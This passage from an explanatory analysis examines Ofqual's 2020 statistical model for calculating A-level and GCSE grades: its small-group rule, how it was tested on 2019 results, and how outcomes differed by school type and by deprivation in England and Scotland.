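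Ofqual calls these "imputed marks". Each grade covers 100 marks, so a U runs from 0 to 100, an E from 100 to 200, and so on up to an A* from 600 to 700. Number the grades from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*. A pupil in place $\rho$ out of $n$, with provisional grade $k$, then gets the mark

$$X = 100\left(k + \frac{P_k - (\rho - 0.5)/n}{P_k - P_{k+1}}\right).$$

The fraction places the pupil within the grade, close to 1 for the strongest and close to 0 for someone who barely made it. (For an A*, there is no higher grade, so $P_{k+1}$ is zero.)

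The pupil in 17th place has the lowest B in the example. The model predicts that 47.5% of the group will get a B or better, and this pupil's position, $(17 - 0.5)/35$, is 47.1%. This pupil's mark is therefore about 401, just above the provisional boundary of 400. The pupil in 18th place has the highest C, with a mark of about 392.

The boards then put the matched pupils from all schools into one national list for each subject. They set the final grade boundaries, or cut-scores, so that the share of pupils at each grade came as close as possible to a national prediction. That prediction was also based on how pupils with similar GCSEs had done in previous years. If the cut-score for a B moved from 400 to 402, the pupil in 17th place would drop to a C. If it fell to 390, the pupil in 18th place would get a B.

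So this last adjustment first affected pupils whose grades had depended on rounding, which was sensible. It could also give a school its first A*. If the school without past A*s had an intake no stronger than before, its best pupil would have a mark of about 593, so a cut-score of 592 would give that pupil an A*. The pupil in 35th place had a mark of about 46, and an E provisionally needed 100, so the adjustment was much less likely to raise that pupil's grade to an E.

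In ordinary years exam boards also use national predictions, but senior examiners then read pupils' scripts before recommending grade boundaries, which they could not do in 2020 because there were no scripts.

*Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* exempted a subject from this step if it had 500 or fewer matched pupils nationally. If fewer than 100 pupils had entered a subject, the boards ignored the model and awarded the CAGs.

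### The rule for small groups

A school's past results are a poor guide to this year's grades if they cover only a few pupils. If four pupils took Latin over three years and one got an A*, that is too little evidence to conclude that a quarter of this year's pupils should get one. Ofqual therefore gave CAGs more weight for small groups.

To decide what counted as small, it used the harmonic mean of the number of pupils this year and the total number in the past data:

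$$H = \frac{2 \times n_{\text{2020}} \times n_{\text{past}}}{n_{\text{2020}} + n_{\text{past}}}.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a group could count as small because it had few pupils now or because it had few in the past. If $H$ was below 5, pupils received their CAGs. If it was 15 or more, the model decided the distribution of grades. Between those thresholds, the boards blended the two, giving the CAGs a weight of

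$$w = \frac{15 - H}{10}.$$

Suppose a school has six pupils taking A-level German this year and had 18 over the previous three years. Then $H$ is $2 \times 6 \times 18 / 24$, which is 9, so the CAGs get a weight of 0.6 and the model gets 0.4.

Say the teacher submitted one A*, two As, two Bs and a C, while the model alone would award one A, two Bs, two Cs and a D. The boards blend the number of pupils at each grade or better. The teacher has three pupils at A or better and the model has one, so the blend is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.2$, which rounds to two. Repeating this for every grade gives:

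| Place in the ranking | CAG | Model alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | A | A* |
| 2 | A | B | A |
| 3 | A | B | B |
| 4 | B | C | B |
| 5 | B | C | C |
| 6 | C | D | C |

All six pupils would have lost a grade with the model alone, but with the blend only the pupils in third and fifth place do.

The thresholds of 5 and 15 are values of $H$, not class sizes. If a school had the same number of A-level pupils in a subject every year, its past total was three times its current number, and $H$ was one and a half times its class size. At such a school, pupils in classes of up to three received their CAGs, and in classes of ten or more the CAGs had no influence on grades.

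The harmonic mean gave less protection to subjects that had grown quickly. If a school has 30 pupils in a subject this year and had only ten in the past, $H$ is 15 and the CAGs are given no weight. The grades of the ten earlier pupils then set the starting point for the 30 new ones, so one U among the ten becomes three Us this year, before any adjustment for the intake.

Ofqual had considered a smoother formula, which gave the CAGs a weight of $6/(H + 6)$. In the fast-growing subject, they would have counted for 29%. But this formula always gives the CAGs some weight, and Ofqual wanted the statistics alone to decide the results of larger groups. It could have stopped using the formula above some size, but then two schools with almost the same number of pupils could have been treated very differently. The sliding scale between 5 and 15 avoided that.

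The smoother formula would have made little difference to the group of 35, because the CAGs would have had a weight of about 11%. Even if the teachers had predicted that everyone would pass, the expected number of Us would still have been close to one, and the pupil in last place would have received a U.

To choose the thresholds, Ofqual ran a simulation on results from 2019, in which schools gave 30% of pupils at each grade the grade above. It compared three pairs of thresholds by how much they would raise the national share of A-level grades at A or better:

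| CAGs alone below | Model alone above | Rise in A grades or better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.43 percentage points |
| 5 | 15 | 0.89 percentage points |
| 10 | 20 | 1.51 percentage points |

Higher thresholds would have protected more pupils from unreliable statistics, but they would have raised national results further above the prediction. Ofqual chose the middle pair of thresholds. The effect on results was much smaller at GCSE, where groups are usually larger, and it varied widely between A-level subjects. In German, which often has small classes, the simulated rise in A* grades was 5.9 percentage points.

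Ofqual could have cancelled this rise by lowering grades in larger groups. It decided against this because teachers' generosity to small classes would then have lowered the grades of pupils in large ones. The order of calculation set out in *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020* prevented this. The boards first set the national cut-scores using the model's marks for every group with a past record, and only then added the CAGs for small groups, so generous CAGs could not push the cut-scores up. They still gave pupils in small groups a relative advantage, which mattered because some types of school have more small classes than others.

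### Schools and pupils without a record

Schools with no past results in a subject, either because they were new or because they had just started teaching it, kept their CAGs however many pupils they had. Ofqual had considered giving them the national distribution of grades, or one borrowed from similar schools. But a school with a single past pupil would have kept its CAGs under the small-group rule, and it seemed unfair to treat a school with none so differently. In 2019, schools without a record in a subject accounted for about 2% of A-level entries.

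Under *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020*, exam boards had to link a school's old identification number to its new one and combine the results, so a school's past results still counted after its number changed.

Private candidates enter an exam through a school that has not taught them, so the school's past results are a poor guide to how well they would do. Some people also feared that schools would rank them low to save the best grades for their own pupils. The boards therefore left most private candidates out of the calculation and put them back into the ranking at the end. A private candidate whose neighbours in the ranking both had a C also got a C. If the neighbours had different grades, the candidate got their own CAG, as long as it lay between those two grades.

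### Why the model ignored improvement

The model pooled a school's results from past years without regard to their order. Suppose a school had 30 pupils each year, and the share with an A or better rose from 10% to 20% to 30%. The pooled share is 20%, so the model starts by predicting six such grades for the 30 pupils of 2020. A year as good as 2019 would have produced nine, and a continuation of the trend would have produced twelve.

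Adjusting for prior attainment might recover part of this loss. If results had risen because the school was attracting pupils with better GCSEs, the new pupils' prior attainment would be above the three-year average and the adjustment would raise the prediction. It would not do so if results had risen because of better teaching.

Ofqual left trends in schools' results out of the model because they rarely last. It cited an analysis of GCSE results in 2015 and 2016, in which only 0.8% of schools improved by more than the national change in both years, and 0.5% declined by more than the national change in both. About 90% of schools had stable results, and another 8.5% went up and then down, or the reverse. A model that extended every recent rise would therefore have predicted many improvements that did not happen. Ofqual also rejected counting only upward trends. Doing so would have raised national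 results and favoured some schools based on a guess. In Ofqual's consultation, 45% of respondents agreed with leaving trends out and 29% had no clear view.

This is a good reason not to assume that a school will keep improving, but a weaker reason to ignore an improvement that has already happened. A school that appointed an excellent chemistry teacher in 2018 might not do better in 2020 than in 2019, but its 2017 results would still be a poor guide to its 2020 results. The boards could have allowed for this by giving the latest year more weight.

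Ofqual's tests give some support to its choice to pool three years of results equally, because the model predicted A-level grades better with three years of data than with one. For most schools, a single year's results are too erratic to rely on. However, the tests did not try giving recent years extra weight. Equal pooling could be better on average and still be unfair to the few schools that had really changed. The exam boards could not identify those schools from three years of grades, and in larger groups the model could not use what their teachers knew.

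## How was the model tested, and what could the test not show?

Nobody could check the 2020 grades against exam results because that summer's exams had been cancelled. Ofqual and the exam boards instead tested the model on 2019. For A levels, they used the model and each school's results from 2016 to 2018 to calculate grades for the pupils of 2019, then compared those grades with the ones the pupils had achieved.

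### Choosing between eleven methods

They tried eleven methods. Each predicted a school's spread of grades and then assigned those grades to pupils in rank order, so the methods differed only in how they made the prediction. Three were versions of the DCP. The other eight used regression, a standard technique for fitting a trend to past data, to predict pupils' marks or grades from their prior attainment.

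The main measure was the share of pupils whose predicted grade exactly matched the grade they had achieved. Ofqual compared the methods on four A levels:

| Exact matches | Biology | French | Drama | Religious studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCP (the version used in 2020) | 65.7% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| Modified DCP | 66.4% | 51.5% | 53.8% | 58.4% |
| Best regression method | 65.7% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
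| Worst regression method | 38.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 33.0% |

Ofqual chose the standard DCP even though the modified DCP, which relied less on a school's history when that history covered few pupils, was slightly more accurate in all four of these subjects and in all four GCSEs that Ofqual compared. Ofqual preferred the standard version because its errors were less closely related to the social make-up of schools. It preferred the DCP to regression partly because four exam boards had to run the same calculation for up to 157 qualifications, and some of the regression models failed to converge. The leading methods were within about two percentage points of each other in accuracy, so these were reasonable grounds for choosing between them.

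### How accurate was the chosen model?

Across 55 A-level subjects, the share of exact matches ranged from 26.7% in Italian to 67.9% in history. Weighting Ofqual's figures by the number of pupils in each subject gives an average of about 61%, so the model got roughly four grades in ten wrong. Leaving out the special rule for small groups probably made the test results look worse in subjects like Italian. Among the 22 GCSEs tested, exact matches ranged from 33.7% in dance to 74.5% in English language.

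In its summary, Ofqual emphasised a more lenient measure, the share of pupils whose predicted grade was within one grade of the real one. This share was above 90% in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than 10 entrants in the subject. With every school included, it was above 90% in 41 subjects. At GCSE, it was above 90% in 12 of the 22 subjects.

It is easy to do well on this measure. Giving a C to all 89 past pupils in Ofqual's example school would have put 70% of them within one grade of their real result. A pupil who would have earned the A needed for a university place, but is given a B, also counts as within one grade.

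The model's accuracy also varied widely between schools, which averages for a whole subject don't show. In *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, Huy Duong, a parent who had foreseen problems with the model before results day, read from Ofqual's charts that it got almost 35% of A-level biology grades wrong in a group of 49 pupils and 45% in a group of 24. Groups of 10 to 24 were the most common size in biology, and most of these were too large for teachers' grades to count. The model was also less accurate in biology at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual pointed out that this did not disadvantage those schools on average, because the errors went in both directions. But pupils at these schools were still more likely to get the wrong grade.

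### The test used the true rank order

In 2020 the model relied on teachers' rankings of their pupils, but teachers had not submitted any rankings in 2019. To test the model on 2019 data, Ofqual instead ranked the pupils in each school by their actual exam marks that year, an order no teacher could have known in advance.

In *A cutting re-mark*, an article in the Royal Statistical Society's magazine, Paulden called this "peeking" at the true rank order and described the accuracy figures as over-optimistic. He credited the point to Tom Haines of the University of Bath.

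The test missed wrong grades caused by mistakes in teachers' rankings, as the example school of 35 pupils shows. The model gave an A to the pupils ranked 4th to 8th and a B to those ranked 9th to 17th. Suppose these totals were right, and that Amira would have come 8th in the exam and Ben 9th. If the teacher ranks Ben just above Amira, Ben gets her A and she gets his B. That one mistake makes two grades wrong, although the school still has the right number of As and Bs. The test used the true order, so it would have scored the model at 100%.

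A bigger misjudgement can change the grades of pupils whom the teacher ranked correctly relative to each other. If the teacher places the best pupil 9th, that pupil gets a B instead of an A*. The pupils who should have been 2nd to 9th each move up a place, so the 4th gets an A* instead of an A, and the 9th gets an A instead of a B. Swapping the pupils in 5th and 6th place changes no grades, because both get an A.

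How often do teachers make such mistakes? Ofqual cited studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades, and concluded that teachers can rank their pupils very accurately. If estimates and results both follow bell curves, a correlation of $r$ means that teachers will put two randomly chosen pupils in the right order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

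If teachers' estimates have a correlation of 0.76 with exam results, teachers would put two randomly chosen pupils in the right order about 77% of the time. For a correlation of 0.85, the figure is about 82%. Teachers will do worse with pupils of similar ability, who are often on either side of a grade boundary. On the other hand, the studies used estimated grades, which contain less detail than a careful ranking. Ofqual also mentioned some evidence that teachers had become less accurate at ranking A-level pupils since the recent reforms, perhaps because fewer pupils took AS exams.

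Gill (2020), in *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades*, measured how much using the true rank order can raise accuracy figures. Gill, who worked for Cambridge Assessment, wanted to know how much assessment pupils would need in 2021 if the pandemic disrupted exams again. A levels usually consist of several papers or pieces of coursework, so he graded pupils on one of these components and compared the result with their final grade. On average, 55.1% of the grades matched. He then imitated Ofqual's test by keeping the number of each grade at each school the same but assigning the grades in the pupils' true final order. The match rate rose to 70.3%.

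On average, a single component's grade correlated with the final grade at 0.82, within the range Ofqual gave for teachers' estimates. If using teachers' rankings lowered the 2020 model's accuracy by the same 15 percentage points, its accuracy at A level would have been about 46%, rather than 61%. This estimate is rough, because a component counts towards the final grade and its errors may differ from a teacher's. For comparison, the research Ofqual reviewed suggested that about half of teachers' estimated grades were exactly right.

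Gill also shortened a GCSE maths paper by removing questions at random. With the true rank order, questions worth about 20 marks were enough to match the 73.5% accuracy Ofqual had reported for GCSE maths. But when pupils received the grades they had earned on those 20 marks alone, only about 41% of the grades were right.

Later evidence also shows that judging individual grades by the overall distribution can be misleading. FFT Education Datalab (2025), an education research group, compared about a million GCSE grades with teachers' final predictions at 740 schools. In English literature, the average predicted grade was almost the same as the average result, but only 34% of predictions were exactly right. Ofqual's test had put the model's accuracy in the same subject at 70%, but that test did not include any ranking errors. Such errors may not explain the whole difference, because some schools'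 predictions were probably too high or too low overall.

The test was still useful for choosing between the eleven methods, since they all had the same advantage, but it was much less useful for estimating how many pupils would get the right grade. Ofqual could have made a better estimate by scrambling the 2019 rankings until they were about as accurate as teachers' judgements and rerunning the test. It had already simulated over-generous teachers to set the thresholds for small groups. After the reversal, Ofqual acknowledged in *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) that it could not guarantee that schools had produced their grades and rankings consistently.

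### Was the model as reliable as ordinary marking?

Ofqual defended the model by comparing it with exams, which are not perfectly reliable either. A pupil's grade depends partly on whether they have a good or bad day and on which questions are set, so no prediction could have matched every grade in 2019.

Ofqual focused on disagreements between examiners. Exam boards monitor these by having senior examiners agree a "definitive" mark for a sample of answers. The boards then slip these answers, unidentified, into other examiners' piles, as Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) describes. Researchers can use the differences between the examiners' marks and the definitive ones to estimate the probability that a pupil receives the grade the senior examiners would have given. In the 2018 update, this probability ranged from 52% for an English language and literature qualification to 96%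 for one in maths. Ofqual concluded that the model's accuracy was broadly comparable to that of exam marking, provided that schools' rank orders were correct.

The two ranges do overlap, but the comparison looks different for individual subjects. The marking figures for economics and English language come from Duong:

| Subject | Definitive grade in ordinary marking | Model's exact matches, A level | Model's exact matches, GCSE |
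|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 96% | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| Economics | 74% | 64.2% | not tested |
| English language | 61% | 65.9% | 74.5% |
| English language and literature | 52% | 64.1% | not tested |

In maths, where marking is very consistent, the model was far less reliable than an exam. Its apparent advantage over an exam in English is suspect. Someone who knew every pupil's definitive grade in advance would have matched only about 52% of the grades awarded in English language and literature, because the others depended on who marked the papers, and a genuine forecast could hardly do better. The model could match 64% because the test ranked pupils by the marks they had received, including any errors by the examiners.

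The marking figures also make exams look less reliable than they are. Two examiners can reasonably give an essay slightly different marks, but the study counted only one mark as correct. Ofqual acknowledged in 2018 that the probabilities would be somewhat higher if it accepted every legitimate mark.

Duong concluded from Ofqual's comparison that a 2020 grade had a 25% to 50% chance of being wrong. He calculated that even at 25%, about 180,000 A-level grades would have been wrong. At the 39% implied by Ofqual's subject figures, the number would have been about 280,000.

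A more sophisticated model might not have helped much. In *Grade expectations* (2022), Wyness, Macmillan and colleagues used machine learning to predict A-level grades from pupils' earlier results. Their models were more accurate than teachers' predictions, but "substantial inaccuracies" remained. The models also underpredicted the grades of high-achieving pupils at state schools and of pupils from poorer families. The researchers suggested that these pupils' results change less predictably over time.

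Teachers' predictions for university applications are a low standard to beat. UCU (2016), the union for university and college staff, reported that only 16% of applicants achieved the total they were predicted across their best three A levels. Most of the others did worse than predicted. This is a strict measure, since one wrong grade can make the total wrong, but universities do consider several grades together when choosing between applicants.

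### What agreement with past grades can show

Ofqual also used the 2019 test to check, for five GCSEs and three A levels, whether the model's errors were related to the sex, ethnicity, family income or special educational needs of a school's pupils. Most of the effects were very small. The largest was in GCSE history, where the model overestimated grades at schools with many white pupils eligible for free school meals, a common sign of low family income. For every 10 percentage points added to these pupils' share of the school, the model overestimated the share of grades at 4 or above by 1.6 points.

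This analysis compared whole schools, so it could not detect bias in how teachers ranked pupils within a school. It also treated the 2019 grades as correct. If $\tilde{Y}$ is again the recorded grade, $Y^*$ the grade that the pupil's knowledge deserved and $\hat{Y}$ the model's grade, the model's real error is

$$\hat{Y} - Y^* = (\hat{Y} - \tilde{Y}) + (\tilde{Y} - Y^*).$$

The test measured only the first bracket, so it could miss biased grades for the same reason as the test in the two-group example, where the same assessors had marked the training and test cases. It could detect a bias only if the bias had recently changed. Suppose an English exam used reading passages that were unfamiliar to pupils at a particular school for reasons unrelated to their English, and that this lowered their results by half a grade every year. The model would predict the lower results correctly and appear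 accurate. If the exam board had replaced the passages in 2019, the results would have risen and the test would have recorded an error.

The 2019 grades were the right standard for Ofqual's stated aim of predicting the results of the cancelled exams, because the 2020 exams would probably have had the same faults. But a university that uses an A-level grade to judge how much English an applicant knows also needs the difference between exam grades and students' actual knowledge to be small, and the test provided no evidence about that.

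## Which pupils and schools gained or lost under the calculated grades?

Nobody knows what grades pupils would have got in the cancelled exams, so critics compared the calculated grades with the centre assessment grades (CAGs) that teachers had submitted, and regulators compared them with earlier years' results. The choice of comparison matters most for poorer pupils, who can appear to have lost out under the first and gained slightly under the second.

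### How many pupils lost a grade?

The model lowered 39.1% of England's 718,276 A-level CAGs, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis*, published that December. Because most pupils take several A levels, far more than 39.1% of them lost at least one grade. Ofqual's analysis contradicts itself about how many. The text gives about 15% of pupils with no changes and about 30% with changes in every subject, but the accompanying table has these figures the other way round:

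| Subjects in which the calculated grade differed from the CAG | Pupils | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41,436 | 15.1% |
| Some | 150,940 | 55.0% |
| None | 82,190 | 29.9% |

The table is almost certainly right. Ofqual also sorted the pupils with at least one change by the direction of the changes, and the total is 192,376, the same as the sum of the table's first two rows. If the text were right, the total would be 233,130.

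Of those 192,376 pupils, 177,196 had only reductions, 7,970 had only increases and 7,210 had both. About 67% of all A-level pupils therefore had at least one grade below their teachers' judgement, while fewer than 6% had at least one above it. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) similarly found that more than two thirds of candidates had at least one A level upgraded after the reversal. It also found that 10% of candidates had calculated grades three or more grades below their CAGs, presumably in total across their subjects.

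Many pupils whose grades were lowered would also have got less than their teachers predicted if they had sat exams, because teachers had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. The number of lowered grades therefore overstates the harm.

### Results by type of school

Ofqual compared the calculated grades for each type of school with that type's 2019 results. Independent schools charge fees, and all the other types in the table below are state-funded. Academies are state schools run independently of local councils, and free schools are similar but newly founded. Secondary moderns mostly teach pupils who did not get into a selective school nearby. The last column is the share of entries in groups so small that pupils kept their CAGs.

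| Type of school or college | CAGs lowered | A or above, 2019 | A or above, calculated | Change in points | Entries in small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33.8% | 43.3% | 48.7% | +5.4 | 8.3% |
| Secondary modern | 34.5% | 16.4% | 19.5% | +3.1 | 7.6% |
| Free school | 38.9% | 26.2% | 29.0% | +2.8 | 17.3% |
| Comprehensive | 41.2% | 19.5% | 22.1% | +2.7 | 5.4% |
| Academy | 39.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | +2.3 | 4.4% |
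| Further education college | 45.6% | 12.3% | 13.7% | +1.5 | 5.9% |
| Selective | 39.1% | 36.0% | 37.3% | +1.3 | 1.9% |
| Sixth-form college | 39.8% | 21.9% | 22.0% | +0.2 | 0.6% |

(Ofqual calculated the changes before rounding.)

Further education colleges had the largest share of CAGs lowered. Even after these heavy cuts, they received slightly more As than in 2019, because their teachers had submitted grades far above the colleges' past results.

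Measured in percentage points, the share of As rose most at independent schools. Part of their lead arises because they have more pupils close to an A than most schools, so the same small improvement in everyone's grades moves more of their pupils over the boundary. Relative to 2019, the share of As rose by about an eighth at independent schools and by slightly more at comprehensives. The share of grades at C or above rose by 2.9 percentage points at independent schools, 2.6 at academies and 7.7 at secondary moderns.

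Sixth-form colleges were the exception, with results rising by only 0.2 points at grade A and 0.1 at grade C. In one sense this was the intended outcome, because the model was meant to keep results close to those of earlier years. But their pupils were competing for university places with pupils from schools whose results had risen more.

### Did small classes cause the difference?

The model used no information about whether a school was independent or state-funded. Ofqual attributed the uneven results to some types of school having more small groups, whose generous CAGs the model did not adjust. Independent schools did have a much larger share of their entries in such groups (8,242 of 98,966) than sixth-form colleges (720 of 119,048).

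The small groups that kept their CAGs account for only about 1 point of the 5.4-point rise in the share of grades at A or above at independent schools. In these groups, 59.7% of grades were A or above. Without them, 90,724 entries remain, and about 47.7% of those received an A or above, which is still 4.4 points higher than the 2019 figure for all entries at independent schools.

Ofqual's small-group figures cover only pupils whose CAGs were not standardised at all. They leave out the partial protection for slightly larger groups, where the boards blended the CAGs with the model's predictions, and count those pupils among the rest. If a school entered seven pupils for chemistry every year, its CAGs would have counted for 45% of the blend. Independent schools probably had many of these blended groups.

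GCSE results suggest that class size mattered a great deal. Fewer groups were small enough to be exempt from the model than at A level, and the difference between independent schools and academies was much smaller. If the calculated GCSE grades had been issued, the share at grade 7 or above, roughly the old A, would have risen by 1.2 percentage points at independent schools and fallen by 0.1 at academies.

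Free schools fit the pattern less well. Their share of entries in small groups was about twice that of independent schools, but their rise in As was only about half as large. Part of the reason may be that keeping CAGs raised grades more where teachers had been more generous. When pupils later received the better of their two grades, which was nearly always the CAG, the share of As was 17.1 points above 2019 at independent schools, compared with 13.6 at free schools and 9.7 at sixth-form colleges.

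Small groups, including the blended ones, are therefore the best available explanation for much of the independent schools' advantage, but Ofqual's figures do not prove that they explain all of it. A strong record helped a school keep its usual share of As, while having classes too small for the record to count helped it exceed that share. This explanation contradicts the common account that independent schools did well because the model rewarded their strong past results.

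### Richer and poorer pupils in England

In *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, Ofqual's researchers Lee, Stringer and Zanini grouped pupils using an official index of how many children in a neighbourhood belong to low-income families. They chose two cut-off scores that divided the pupils of 2020 into thirds, and applied the same cut-offs to 2018 and 2019. Their A-level comparison covered 30 subjects at 2,547 schools and colleges that had entries in all three years. It left out maths, which had a newer syllabus.

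Ofqual's *Annex Q* used the same thirds to compare the CAGs with the calculated grades:

| | 2019 results | CAGs | Calculated grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A or above** | | | |
| Poorest third | 20.0% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
| Richest third | 27.6% | 39.7% | 28.3% |
| Gap in points | 7.6 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| **C or above** | | | |
| Poorest third | 72.6% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| Richest third | 80.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
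| Gap in points | 7.7 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

At grade A, the richest third's share was 11.4 points lower under the model than under the CAGs, and the poorest third's was 10.4 points lower. At grade C, the poorest third's share fell by 10.4 points and the richest third's by 8.3. Whether the model widened or narrowed the gap at grade C depends on the baseline, because the gap was 2.1 points wider than under the CAGs but 1.3 points narrower than in 2019.

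The cut at grade C can be larger for poorer pupils even if the model is no harsher on them, because more of them are close to the boundary between a C and a D. Generous teachers therefore lift more of them over it, and removing the generosity pushes more of them back. Among the poorest third, 25.4% of the calculated grades were below a C, and teachers had put about 41% of those at C or above. For the richest third, the figures were 19.0% and about 44%. (The 41% and 44% are rough estimates because they ignore the few grades that the model raised.) By this measure, the model overruled teachers slightly less often for the poorest third.

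The results are less favourable to Ofqual when poverty is measured by eligibility for free school meals. Eligible pupils received an A or above for 18.1% of their entries in 2019 and 18.0% under the calculated grades. For other pupils whose eligibility was known, the share rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. The gap at grade A and above widened by one percentage point, although Lee and colleagues wrote that the calculated grades "neither introduced new, nor exacerbated any existing, attainment gaps".

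The change was small, about 240 grades out of these pupils' 23,833 entries. The gap had also narrowed by 0.6 points between 2018 and 2019, when everyone sat exams, so some movement is normal. Pupils on free school meals in 2020 had slightly lower average GCSE results than those in 2019, while other pupils' averages were the same. Once Lee and colleagues controlled for GCSE results and other characteristics, the change was no longer statistically significant.

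The same analysis used about 1.1 million entries in ten large subjects to check whether pupils with similar GCSEs and backgrounds fared differently in 2020 than in 2019. Under the calculated grades, Black pupils' chance of a C or above fell by about 2 percentage points relative to comparable white pupils. The fall was statistically significant, but Lee and colleagues highlighted only effects of at least a tenth of a standard deviation, and this one was about half that size. They tested so many differences that a few could have arisen by chance, and the fall could reflect a real change in attainment rather than biased ranking. It still deserved more attention, because the finding of "no evidence" of systematic bias depends partly on where the researchers set their threshold.

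The socio-economic data were also incomplete, because about 44% of entries from independent schools and 43% from sixth-form colleges had no neighbourhood score. Together, these schools and colleges supplied more than three quarters of the entries with no score. Independent schools had the largest rise in As in the table and sixth-form colleges had the smallest, so their results largely cancel out in the "unknown" group, whose share of As rose by an unremarkable 0.6 points. The comparison of rich and poor neighbourhoods could therefore look reassuring even though independent schools had gained an advantage.

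### The poorest areas of Scotland

The gap between the two baselines was much larger in Scotland. Scottish pupils usually apply to university with Highers, which many take at about 17, and a pass is a grade from A to C. SQA's *2020 Alternative Certification Model* (2020), the Scottish Qualifications Authority's own equality assessment, gives the pass rates by how deprived the pupil's home postcode is:

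| Pupils' home areas | 2019 pass rate | Teachers' estimates, 2020 | Results on 4 August 2020 | Cut from estimates | Change on 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 65.3% | 85.1% | 69.9% | −15.2 | +4.6 |
| Second fifth | 68.3% | 86.3% | 73.8% | −12.5 | +5.5 |
| Middle fifth | 73.4% | 88.2% | 77.3% | −10.9 | +3.9 |
| Fourth fifth | 76.9% | 89.6% | 80.6% | −9.0 | +3.7 |
| Least deprived fifth | 81.7% | 91.5% | 84.6% | −6.9 | +2.9 |

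Tes reported on results day that moderation had cut the pass rate for Scottish Highers by more than twice as much in the most deprived areas as in the least deprived. But compared with 2019, the most deprived areas had gained more. The gap in pass rates between the least and most deprived fifths was 16.4 percentage points in 2019, would have been 6.4 on teachers' estimates, and was 14.7 in the August results. The most deprived areas also gained more than the least deprived in the other two main qualifications, National 5s and Advanced Highers.

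Unlike in England, having more pupils near the pass mark does not seem to explain the whole difference in cuts between the most and least deprived areas. About half of the results below a C in the most deprived areas belonged to pupils whose teachers had expected a pass, compared with about 45% in the least deprived.

### Which comparison is fairer?

The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. For any group of pupils, let $T$ be the pass rate according to their teachers, $C$ the rate after moderation and $E$ the rate that exams would have produced. Then

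$$T - C = (T - E) + (E - C).$$

The cut that critics complained about, $T - C$, is the sum of the teachers' overestimate, $T - E$, and the passes that moderation wrongly took away, $E - C$. Only the second part is a loss compared with what the group would have achieved in exams. Nobody knows $E$, so critics who count the whole cut as harm assume that teachers were right, while regulators who rely on earlier years assume that the 2020 exams would have produced similar results.

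The regulators' best evidence comes from the estimates that Scottish teachers submitted in 2019, when pupils also sat the exams. At state schools, teachers overestimated the Higher pass rate in the most deprived areas by 7.6 points and underestimated it in the least deprived areas by 2.1, a difference of 9.7 points. In 2020, moderation cut the pass rate by 8.3 points more in the most deprived areas than in the least deprived. If teachers' errors followed the same pattern in both years, they could account for all of the extra cut. Research on teachers' predictions in England also found more overprediction for disadvantaged pupils in general, though less for those with high attainment.

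The SQA warned against comparing the two sets of estimates, because the 2020 estimates became the basis for pupils' results and teachers produced them differently. Teachers may have taken more care in 2020, or felt more pressure to be generous. Even so, the whole difference would be unfair only if teachers in deprived areas had become much better at predicting pass rates within a year.

Nicola Sturgeon defended the August results by arguing that nobody would have believed a rise in the pass rate from 65% to 85% in the poorest areas. The rate there had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since 2016, and schools had been closed since March, so a 20-point rise in one year was hard to believe.

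Barry Black, a postgraduate who criticised the Scottish system in Tes, accepted that this was partly true and that any system would have needed moderation. But he objected to how heavily the SQA had relied on past results, and thought optimism alone could not explain why teachers in deprived areas predicted so many more passes than the model did. This is a stronger argument than the size of the cut alone, because teachers had seen these pupils' work and the past results came from other pupils. A pupil in a deprived area who had improved on previous years could not prove it before results day.

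Critics could add that leaving the gap unchanged is a low standard of fairness. The pass rate in the poorest areas was already 16 points lower in 2019, which was a serious problem, and moderation reproduced most of that gap for pupils who had not sat an exam. The regulators could reply that their job was to estimate exam results, and that exams would probably have reproduced the gap too. Lee and colleagues used this argument to justify comparing gaps with those of earlier years, and added that an unbiased assessment reveals real differences in attainment without creating or removing them.

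The regulators have the better case about whole groups, at least if the aim was to predict exam results. Their figures show little sign that poorer pupils as a group did worse than they would have in exams. This was unlikely to comfort many pupils. The Scottish Government's *Equality impact assessment 2020 results teacher lecturer estimates* noted that pass rates had risen more in the most deprived areas than in the least deprived, but acknowledged that many young people felt statistical modelling had determined their future.

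### Outstanding pupils at weak schools

A group's average can be right even if many of its members' grades are wrong. Suppose a pupil in a poor neighbourhood deserves an A* but gets an A because her school has not had an A* for years. A weaker pupil in an equally poor neighbourhood gets an A* he doesn't deserve because his school usually gets several. The share of A*s among poor pupils and the national total are both still correct.

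Lee and colleagues found good evidence against the claim that the model generally marked down bright pupils from poor areas. They took the third of A-level pupils with the best GCSE results and grouped them by how poor their neighbourhoods were. Compared with 2019, the share of grades at A or above rose by 3.8 percentage points for those from the poorest neighbourhoods and by 3.7 for those from the richest.

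Grouping pupils by neighbourhood is not much use for finding exceptional pupils at weak schools. The top third is far too broad a group, and a pupil's neighbourhood is a poor guide to the school's past results. If 400 pupils in the top third had each lost one A, in line with the lowest estimate in Cambridge Assessment's July warning, the group's share of As would have fallen by only a quarter of a percentage point, which is less than it can change between two ordinary years.

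National totals do not reveal such cases either. The model gave three A*s to 2,996 of the pupils taking exactly three A levels, compared with 3,007 in 2019. It could have come this close to the 2019 total while giving some of those grades to the wrong pupils.

Looking for the biggest differences between CAGs and calculated grades would not have solved the problem either. Ofqual later distinguished between pupils whose calculated grade was far from their CAG and pupils who were unusually able for their school. A two-grade drop may reflect an overgenerous teacher, and a pupil who drops only from an A* to an A may have lost a grade she would certainly have earned.

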